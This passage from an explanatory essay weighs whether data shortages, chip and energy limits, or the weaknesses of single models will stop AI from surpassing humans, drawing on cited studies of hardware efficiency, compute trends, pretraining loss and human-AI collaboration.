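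The prompt matters just as much. If the question describes the lift, or even states that gravity needs a new theory, the examiners have done some of Einstein's work. They could also give a model too much credit if it produced 10,000 theories and they picked the one they recognised. It would be fairer for the model to choose between its theories itself, by checking them against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers in 1911 knew that the orbit drifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives the right figure. If a model derived this figure without help, from text with no leaks, that would be strong evidence that training on human work does not confine AI to human concepts.

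We would learn much less from a failure. Thousands of physicists had access to the same literature in 1911, and nearly all of them failed too. An AI could be better than every physicist alive then except Einstein and still not pass, so a failure would not show that AI is stuck below human level. It could also be due to a lack of data, since there may never be enough text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's best. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. The trend across larger and larger vintage models would be more informative than any single failure.

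### Running out of human text

Developers want more text for each new generation of models, but people do not write it fast enough. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the supply of suitable human text could run out this decade. The supply of images, sound and especially video may last longer.

Models can also be trained on text that other models have written, but Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models got worse when each generation trained on the unfiltered output of the one before. One reason is that rare information disappears. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the fact is lost to every later generation. Mistakes also build up, because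 each new model learns its predecessor's errors as if they were facts.

Filtering can make a model's output useful for training. If a model gets 60% of its calculations right and a checker discards the rest, the remaining examples are all correct, so they are better than the model's unfiltered output. Keeping the original human text in the training data also helps preserve rare material. Genewein and colleagues cite several methods that have successfully trained models on generated text after selecting or improving it. They also expect useful data from the many people who use AI every day and from simulations. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a huge number of automatically generated tasks in a simulated world. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the data shortage could slow progress but is probably not a fundamental obstacle.

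The shortage reflects the fact that models learn less efficiently than people. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day from birth will have met about 220 million by the age of 20. Qwen3-4B, which few people would consider an expert, trained on more than 100,000 times as much. If models could learn as efficiently as people, there would be no shortage. But we can't infer from this inefficiency how capable models will become, and a shortage would stop AI at whatever level it had reached by then, which in mathematics is already above the best humans.

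The shortage should be most serious in subjects where people have written little and computers cannot check the answers. A company can generate as many algebra problems as it can afford to solve, but it has to wait for clinical trials to get reliable data on how patients respond to a drug that nobody has taken yet.

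## Will chips, memory or energy stop progress before AI surpasses humans?

A shortage of text limits what developers can teach a model, and physical resources could also run short, because every calculation takes energy and every chip has to fetch data from memory. Physics sets a minimum for some of these requirements, but today's chips are still far above it. The more serious arguments concern which chips manufacturers know how to make, and how much electricity and money AI companies can find for them.

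### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

- k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy.
- T is the temperature in kelvins, about 300 in a warm room.
- ln 2 is about 0.69. It appears because a bit has two possible values.

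Erasing one bit of memory at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. This minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before erasure, a memory cell may hold 0 or 1, and afterwards it holds 0 in either case. Because the cell has fewer possible states, its entropy falls, and it must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much.

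Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rates its 2024 B200 chip at 2.25 million billion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, using 1,000 watts. That is about 4.4 × 10^−13 joules per operation, or about 150 million times Landauer's minimum.

The comparison overstates the room for improvement, because one operation involves many bits. To multiply two numbers, a circuit multiplies each digit of one by each digit of the other and then adds up the rows, much as in long multiplication. For 16-bit numbers this takes roughly 60 to 120 one-bit products, depending on the format, and the additions take more steps. Nearly every step erases an earlier result by overwriting it. If a whole operation erases about 1,000 bits, the minimum energy is 3 × 10^−18 joules, and the B200 uses about 150,000 times that.

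Chips of the present kind will reach other limits before Landauer's bound. Their transistors need extra energy to switch reliably, charging and discharging their wires uses energy, and some current leaks away. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that these losses would limit such chips to about 200 times the energy efficiency of those available then. This rough estimate is a better guide to the next few decades than Landauer's bound.

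Landauer's bound applies to brains too, so it isn't a limit specific to machines. The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* uses it to argue that AI can't improve itself at an ever faster rate. Even if that is right, it would still allow AI to go far beyond human level.

### What the brain does with 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how much computing it does. Without that figure, no one can check whether digital chips are hopelessly inefficient by comparison, as many people infer.

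In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain's performance at its tasks. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If a signal crosses each synapse between once every ten seconds and once a second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10^21.

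The table shows how much power B200 chips running at full speed would draw to supply each amount, excluding cooling and other equipment. The last column uses an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Operations per second | Power | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4.4 watts | 1 cent |
| 10^15 | 440 watts | $1 |
| 10^17 | 44 kilowatts | $107 |
| 10^21 | 440 megawatts | about $1 million |

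On the lowest estimate, the chip is already more efficient than the brain. On the middle one, it needs about 22 times as much power as the brain, but that power still costs much less than an employee. Only in the last row would energy clearly be an obstacle. These figures assume that we have the right program, and chips rarely run at full speed, but they make it hard to argue that machines with human-level intelligence would take too much power to run.

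The brain uses far less energy to learn than an AI model uses in training. It uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years, while a training run of 10^26 operations on B200 chips working at a fifth of their full speed would use about 60 million kilowatt-hours. However, a company needs to train a model only once and can then run many copies of it.

### Moving data costs more than calculating with it

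In 2014 the engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that multiplying two 32-bit numbers on the chips of the time took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), whereas fetching one such number from a separate memory chip took about 640. Both operations now use less energy, but multiplying still uses less than fetching.

A language model makes this worse because it has so many weights. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. A B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so reading the weights once takes 12.5 milliseconds. Each weight needs a multiplication and an addition, and the chip can do these 200 billion operations in less than 0.05 milliseconds. If the chip serves one user, its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

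Companies reduce the memory bottleneck by serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for a hundred conversations, so it does a hundred times as much arithmetic for each weight it reads. But it must still read each conversation's own stored data separately.

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) that most people who write about AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it takes place in physical space. A chip keeps the data it needs soonest in small memories, called caches, close to its arithmetic circuits. A larger cache holds more but is slower because it extends farther from those circuits. Smaller transistors greatly improve arithmetic circuits but help memory less. A manufacturer could therefore build a chip with far more arithmetic circuits than its memory could keep supplied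 with data.

### Dettmers's case against further progress

Dettmers argues that the hardware behind AI's progress has almost stopped improving. AI mostly runs on GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics. He says that their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once, such as circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic, faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits.

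Shorter numbers are the clearest example. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Each time engineers halve the length, the same memory holds twice as many weights and delivers them twice as fast. Networks still work surprisingly well with these shorter numbers. But a 4-bit weight can be halved only twice more before it is a single bit, and the losses in accuracy get harder to make up. Dettmers, who did much of the research on which short formats work best, concludes that any further change will improve one thing only by making another worse.

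His other main premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. The best-known evidence is a scaling law that researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published in 2020. Under this law, a model's prediction error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used in training. Cutting the error by 10% therefore takes about eight times as much computation, because 0.9^−20 ≈ 8. Another 10% cut takes eight times as much again, or about 64 times the original amount.

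Dettmers accepts that scaling works, but argues that companies got steady progress from steadily rising budgets because GPUs were improving rapidly. Without better GPUs, he argues, the budgets have to grow exponentially. In December 2025 he predicted that further scaling would become physically infeasible in one or two years. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027, and considers the transformer close to the best design that physics allows.

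He extends the argument to people. A larger brain would need more energy, and he argues that a pregnant woman's gut could not absorb enough food to supply two such brains. He concludes that human intelligence has reached a physical limit and that digital computation is close to "the same limits". But digestion, childbirth and skull size don't constrain a data centre, so a limit on the human body gives no reason to think that machines will stop at the same level.

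His conclusion also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes doing economically useful physical work. He expects robots to progress slowly because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. He may well be right, but slow progress in robotics has little bearing on whether AI can surpass people at cognitive tasks.

### How much capacity do today's chips waste?

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the company Together AI, replied within days. The company's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his argument that the constraints are real but AI is still far from reaching them. Training runs for leading open models often used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and models in use often used less than 10%. Better software and designing chips and programs together could recover some of the unused capacity. Training with 4-bit numbers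 would also help.

This is a good but limited reply to the claim that nothing is left to gain. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, which equals about eight months of growth in AI computing at the recent rate. Using the idle capacity is therefore another one-off gain of the kind Dettmers describes, and it can delay a limit but not remove it.

Fu's second point is stronger. The models available in late 2025 had been trained on older, smaller clusters of chips, so it was too early to judge the hardware by them. DeepSeek-V3, one of his examples, was trained on about 2,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 B200s has roughly 110 times the arithmetic capacity. Together AI also reports that models were already helping people write faster low-level programs for GPUs, so AI itself may recover some of the wasted capacity.

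Dettmers notes that small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached nearly the level of the leading laboratories with far fewer resources. He takes this as a warning to investors that expensive hardware may not protect a company from competitors. But it also counts against his own conclusion, because if better methods can replace that much hardware, limits on hardware are less likely to limit intelligence.

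### What has happened to the chips?

Nvidia's figures for four generations of data-centre chips allow a partial test. The figures are all for 16-bit numbers, so they exclude any gains from the move to 8 and 4 bits. The 2017 chip already had specialised circuits for neural networks and fast stacked memory, two other one-off features on Dettmers's list.

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Picojoules per operation | Operations per byte read |
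|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 2.4 | 139 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 1.3 | 201 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 0.7 | 295 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 281 |

Operations per joule rose more than fivefold in seven years, or about 27% a year, so efficiency did not stand still. A V100 cost very roughly $10,000 and a B200 $30,000 to $40,000, so the price of an operation fell by a similar factor. The last column supports Dettmers on memory. Arithmetic speed grew about twice as fast as the speed of reading data between 2017 and 2022, though the gap did not widen further with the B200.

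He wrote that we had essentially seen the last generation of significant improvements. A month later, Nvidia announced its Rubin chip, which it says can run models with 4-bit numbers up to five times as fast as the B200. Part of the gain comes from drawing more power, but none comes from using shorter numbers. Memory speed rose less than threefold, to 22 trillion bytes a second. Progress in chips has become slower and more expensive, but it has not ended.

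### Three sources of growth

Even a complete halt in chip progress would not stop AI, because chips are only one source of additional computing. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these multiply *effective compute*, the amount of computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, by about 11 a year. This estimate is rounded down to ten, though the true figure could be significantly larger or smaller.

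If progress depends on the logarithm of effective compute, as Dettmers's premise implies, then each tenfold increase brings the same improvement. One can then work out how much slower progress would be if some of the trends stopped:

| What continues | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends | 11.25 times | 11 months |
| Spending and algorithms | 7.5 times | 14 months |
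| Chips and algorithms | 4.5 times | 18 months |
| Algorithms alone | 3 times | 25 months |

So if Dettmers were entirely right about chips, each step would take about three months longer. If spending also stopped growing, progress would slow to less than half its present speed.

The last row is the most doubtful, because algorithms may improve partly thanks to larger experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure the improvement directly by training small models on every combination of published methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Together, that is a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year rather than 3. At that rate, algorithms alone would take more than three and a half years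 to bring a tenfold increase.

Patel and Han used fairly easy tests and at most 10^19 operations per model, which is tiny by current standards. They think better data may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of better designs was to make very large training runs possible. Their experiment can't show that benefit, but it does suggest that the threefold figure is less secure than Moore's law, the long-standing trend behind the figure for chips.

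### Electricity and money

Of the three trends, only the growth in spending clearly can't continue for long. If spending started at $100 billion a year and grew 2.5 times a year, after a decade it would reach about $950 trillion a year, roughly eight times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues calculate that a decade of all three trends would bring 10 billion times today's effective compute, but they also consider the case in which investment slows.

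Electricity leads to a similar conclusion. In a comment on the forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, one reader expected the growth in training computation to continue until 2026, when AI companies would finish their first 1-gigawatt campuses, each using about the output of a nuclear reactor. If a company's power demand then grew 2.5 times a year, in line with its spending, it would need nearly 100 gigawatts after five years, about a fifth of average US electricity use. Even with enough money, building power stations and transmission lines on that scale takes many years.

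For now, though, training may use less power than the size of these campuses suggests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had been much higher. By the calculation above, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60 million kilowatt-hours, which costs around $6 million. A 1-gigawatt campus could supply that in two and a half days, or perhaps five with cooling and other equipment. Companies use much of their computing for experiments and serving customers, but existing power stations could still support single training runs many times larger.

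Genewein and colleagues think effective compute might keep growing without major obstacles until at least 2030, when it would be about 1,000 times today's level. They consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by then. A slowdown in the 2030s seems likely to me, but only because spending can't keep growing at its current pace, which doesn't determine how capable AI will be by then.

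### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Dettmers's forecast can also be checked against how well new models predict text. Developers rarely publish this figure, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did so on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that companies use it as a shared measure of progress and agree on safety standards around it.

The figure is the *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, which is the average of the training penalty −ln q over a large amount of text. Here q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

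OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own projects that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of 17% a year in the second. On this fit, more than half of the total improvement since 2022 came in about nine months.

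The exact ratio is uncertain. METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

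#### A breakthrough or a backlog?

If the acceleration is real, it might still be temporary, because OpenAI may have been catching up. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and started to fall again with GPT-5.3. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, attributes this to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together.

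Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in 2026 on this curve, but the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

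Neither explanation gives much support to Dettmers's argument. He wrote that the gains from scaling in 2025 were unimpressive and that 2026 and 2027 needed to be better, and 2026 was. His deadline has not passed, and a backlog can be cleared only once, but there is no sign in the data so far of a physical limit on pretraining. We can't tell from the data how much of the improvement came from hardware. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training computation in place of dates, which would help to answer that question.

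#### Why loss is only part of the picture

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses were nearly identical, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning.

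Conversely, a sudden fall in loss need not bring a sudden jump in ability. Techkoll reports that two capability indexes, including METR's, show no break in their trends when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of thought, and that this skill had been raising test results while loss stayed flat. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a future plateau in pretraining would not by itself show that AI had stopped improving.

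### Does AI need a different kind of chip?

If chips use energy mainly to move weights to the arithmetic circuits, one remedy is to do the arithmetic where the weights are stored. *Neuromorphic* chips copy this and other features of the brain. IBM's NorthPole, from 2023, spreads its memory among its processing units. In a standard image-recognition test, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar technology. However, one chip holds only about 200 million bytes, so the 100-billion-weight model described above would need around 500 of them.

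Intel's 2024 Hala Point system imitates biology more closely. Its artificial neurons communicate in brief spikes and use little energy when inactive. It has 1.15 billion neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. At that rate, a system with as many neurons as a human brain could draw nearly 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times what the brain uses. Copying the brain's general design isn't enough to match its efficiency.

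*Analog* chips use the physics of electric circuits to multiply and add. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a tiny component, meaning how easily current flows through it. The current through the component equals the voltage across it times its conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up, which gives the sum of the products. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five such chips, almost as accurately as ordinary software. The chips performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, compared with 4.5 trillion for a B200 on 8-bit numbers. But the components are noisy and drift over time, and converting signals between analog and digital form uses up some of the energy saved.

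*Optical* chips calculate with light. In 2025 the company Lightmatter demonstrated one that ran several standard neural networks, including a language model, nearly as accurately as a digital chip. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 1.2 picojoules per operation, nearly three times as much energy as the B200 uses. For now, light is probably more useful for carrying data between chips than for calculating within them.

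All of these chips are prototypes or have narrow uses, and none has trained a leading model. They could matter a good deal if electricity becomes the main constraint in the 2030s. But the systems that proved new theorems in 2026 ran on digital chips, which waste energy moving data, so machines evidently don't need brain-like hardware to surpass people at mathematics.

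## Could groups of AI systems, or people working with them, pass limits that bind a single model?

Most arguments for limits on AI concern one model working alone, but in practice models work with people and, increasingly, with other models. A weakness in one model matters much less if a partner can make up for it, just as a good accountant can make up for a founder who is bad with money. A *hybrid system* is a combination of people and AI working on a task together.

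### From symbiosis to computer-assisted chess

In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. He had kept a record of his own work and found that he spent about 85% of his thinking time preparing to think, for instance by finding data and plotting graphs. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart published a plan for "augmenting human intellect" with better tools, and his laboratory later invented the computer mouse.

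Neither plan needed a machine as intelligent as a person. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He accepted that machines might eventually outdo people at thinking, and guessed that the partnership could last 10 years or 500 before then.

In chess, a person working with a computer had an advantage over a computer alone for about 20 years. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player.

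Chess programs then became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, nearly all games between the leading players now end in draws. This may be partly because perfect play leads to a draw, but so many draws leave little room for a person to add anything.

### Better than a person, or better than both?

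In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) define such partnerships as ones in which people and AI achieve better results together than either could separately, and keep improving by learning from each other. Much of the evidence for the benefits of AI shows only that people do better with AI than without it, which is a lower standard.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human-AI pairs meet its lower standard, *augmentation*, if they outperform people working alone, and its higher standard, *synergy*, if they outperform whichever partner is better alone. To compare different tasks, the paper divides each difference in average performance by the typical spread of scores to get a number called g. For augmentation, g was 0.64, so the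 average pair did better than roughly 74% of people working alone. For synergy, g was −0.23, so pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone.

Combining people with AI improved on the people's performance when they were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 90%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

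### How a person can make a good system worse

A simple equation shows why adding a person can backfire:

pair's accuracy = a + c × (1 − a) − s × a

- a is the AI's accuracy when it works alone.
- c is the share of the AI's mistakes that the person corrects.
- s is the share of the AI's right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones.

Suppose a person corrects 30% of the AI's mistakes and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases as the AI improves.

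| AI right alone | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90 | 35 | 755 |
| 800 | 60 | 40 | 820 |
| 900 | 30 | 45 | 885 |
| 980 | 6 | 49 | 937 |

The person is equally skilled in every row. They help until the AI is right about 86% of the time. Above that, they change more right answers to wrong ones than they correct, because the AI makes fewer mistakes.

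A sensible person would overrule a better AI less often. But Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), who analysed seven clinical case studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI's large advantage erodes people's habit of correcting it. If people stop correcting the AI altogether, the pair performs exactly as well as the AI alone. To do better, a person has to know in which cases the AI is likely to be wrong, not just that it is usually right.

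### Have stronger models changed the pattern?

Nearly all the AI in the 2024 analysis was older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and the pairs again did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 results. The researchers checked the agents' work on small samples, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably underrepresented.

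*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 74% for doctors with ordinary resources, 76% for doctors who could also use GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The doctors using GPT-4 may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

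A better procedure can help people benefit more from AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each diagnosed independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial was too small to establish that the AI alone was better than clinicians working with it, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's score.

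In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to send each question to either a person or an AI model, whichever was more likely to be right. On tasks ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception, GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered 68.9% of the questions correctly. Combining its answers with those of online participants raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have scored about 78%. The model's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify which questions people should answer instead. Doctors or engineers answering questions in their own fields might have added more.

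In some experiments, people working with AI do outperform both people alone and AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71%, but people who could converse with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39% alone, improved people's results considerably. In another dataset, people who received fixed AI advice they could not discuss did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation seems to help people notice mistakes.

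Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at solving problems alone. At least 38% of the variation in people's skill with AI could not be predicted from their solo skill. So the person who does a job best alone may not be the best choice to do it with AI.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with advice from a language model and a conventional planning algorithm did about 10% better than the best result without that collaboration. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 written cases. Groups of several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because people and models made different mistakes that tended to cancel out.

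These studies show that synergy is possible, but it doesn't usually happen when people are just told to do their jobs with a chatbot. Synergy seems most likely when people and machines have different information or make different mistakes, and when the procedure makes good use of these differences.

### The missing group in the mammography trial

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how easily people can confuse augmentation with synergy. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the trial, an AI program scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two examined it. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

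*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In the AI group, 82 women had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 93 in the other group, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

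This trial is excellent evidence that radiologists do better with AI. It can't show whether radiologists using AI do better than AI alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by AI. There were good ethical reasons not to leave their diagnoses to a machine. The trial's results are compatible with the program alone catching 76% of cancers with equally few false alarms, which would mean the radiologists improved the result, or 85%, which would mean they made it worse.

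The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. For every 100 cancers that two radiologists found, one radiologist with AI found 104 (uncertainty range 100 to 109), and AI alone found 98 (93 to 104). This suggests that adding a radiologist to the AI helped find more cancers, but the two ranges overlap.

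AI can also find more cancers than a single radiologist. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's program caught 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 earlier mammograms, while the first radiologist to read them had caught 43.7%. Both figures are much lower than the Swedish ones, partly because this study followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the screening. The program raised slightly more false alarms than the radiologists. In live use, it also needed recalibrating because the new mammograms differed from the old ones, so people still had to monitor it.

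### Could a direct link to the brain help?

If people are slow to understand and instruct machines, connecting the two directly might help. A *brain-computer interface* records electrical activity in the brain and translates it into commands or text. The best results so far come from people with paralysis, for whom the technology can be life-changing.

In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer speak clearly, at 62 words a minute with about 75% accuracy. A team at the University of California, Davis reached about 97% accuracy in 2024, at roughly half that speed. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. In 2024 the company Neuralink reported that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse.

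English text carries about one bit of information per letter because much of it is predictable. At six characters a word, including the space, 62 words a minute is about 6 bits a second, and conversation is about 15. Today's implants partly restore an ability most people already have, and none yet lets a person communicate faster than by talking.

A better implant may not help much, because the brain itself could be the bottleneck. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whether they are typing, talking or solving a Rubik's cube. Their way of counting is open to dispute, but reading speed also suggests that the brain is the limit. If 10,000 AI agents each wrote 75 words a second, a person reading four words a second would need 52 hours to read one second of their output.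 Sending the text straight to the visual cortex wouldn't help unless the person could also understand it faster.

### What a group of models can get around

A group of AI agents does not have this problem, since its members can read as fast as they write. Genewein and colleagues list several other advantages that human organisations lack. A company can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned on the job, whereas training another surgeon takes over a decade. Copies can share their experience directly, even by averaging the weight changes that each one's experience would produce. They also communicate so quickly that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so they may need fewer layers of management.

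Using many models together gets around some limits but not others. A group of programs is itself a program, so 10,000 models can't solve the halting problem any more than one can. Adding models also helps little when each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work. In the same time, 10,000 models can handle only about 13 more choices than one model, because 2^13 ≈ 8,000.

Practical weaknesses are easier to get around. If a document is too long for one model's input, many models can each read a part. Even catastrophic forgetting matters less in a group. A company can train one copy on its legal files and another on its chemistry research. If the legal training makes the first copy worse at chemistry, the company can still use the second. It can also make as many copies of each specialist as it needs.

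However, Genewein and colleagues note that specialists in today's AI groups are often the same general model with different instructions. Telling one copy it is a lawyer and another it is a chemist gives neither new knowledge. Such groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and it is an open question how much more nearly identical models can do together than separately. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are worse at checking each other than a mixed group of people and machines.

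The abstraction barrier, if it exists, is harder for a group to pass, because a thousand copies of a model that cannot form a new basic concept might also be unable to form one together. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group could still reach superintelligence through scale alone. They find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would be a step beyond human-level AI.

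That is persuasive for work that divides well, but numbers don't always make up for a lack of individual ability. In 1999 Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Helped by some strong young players who advised it, the team did far better than its average member would have, and Kasparov found the game exhausting.

### The steps that nobody can share

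Parallel work has a mathematical limit as well. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that some steps of a job have to wait for others, and that adding more processors does not speed these up. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If a research project would take one agent 1,000 hours, and 50 of those hours go to steps that depend on one another, the serial fraction s is 0.05.

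- With 20 agents, the project takes 50 + 950/20 = 97.5 hours, which is about 10 times as fast.
- With 10,000 agents, it takes 50 + 950/10,000 ≈ 50.1 hours, about 20 times as fast.
- With any number of agents, it takes at least 50 hours.

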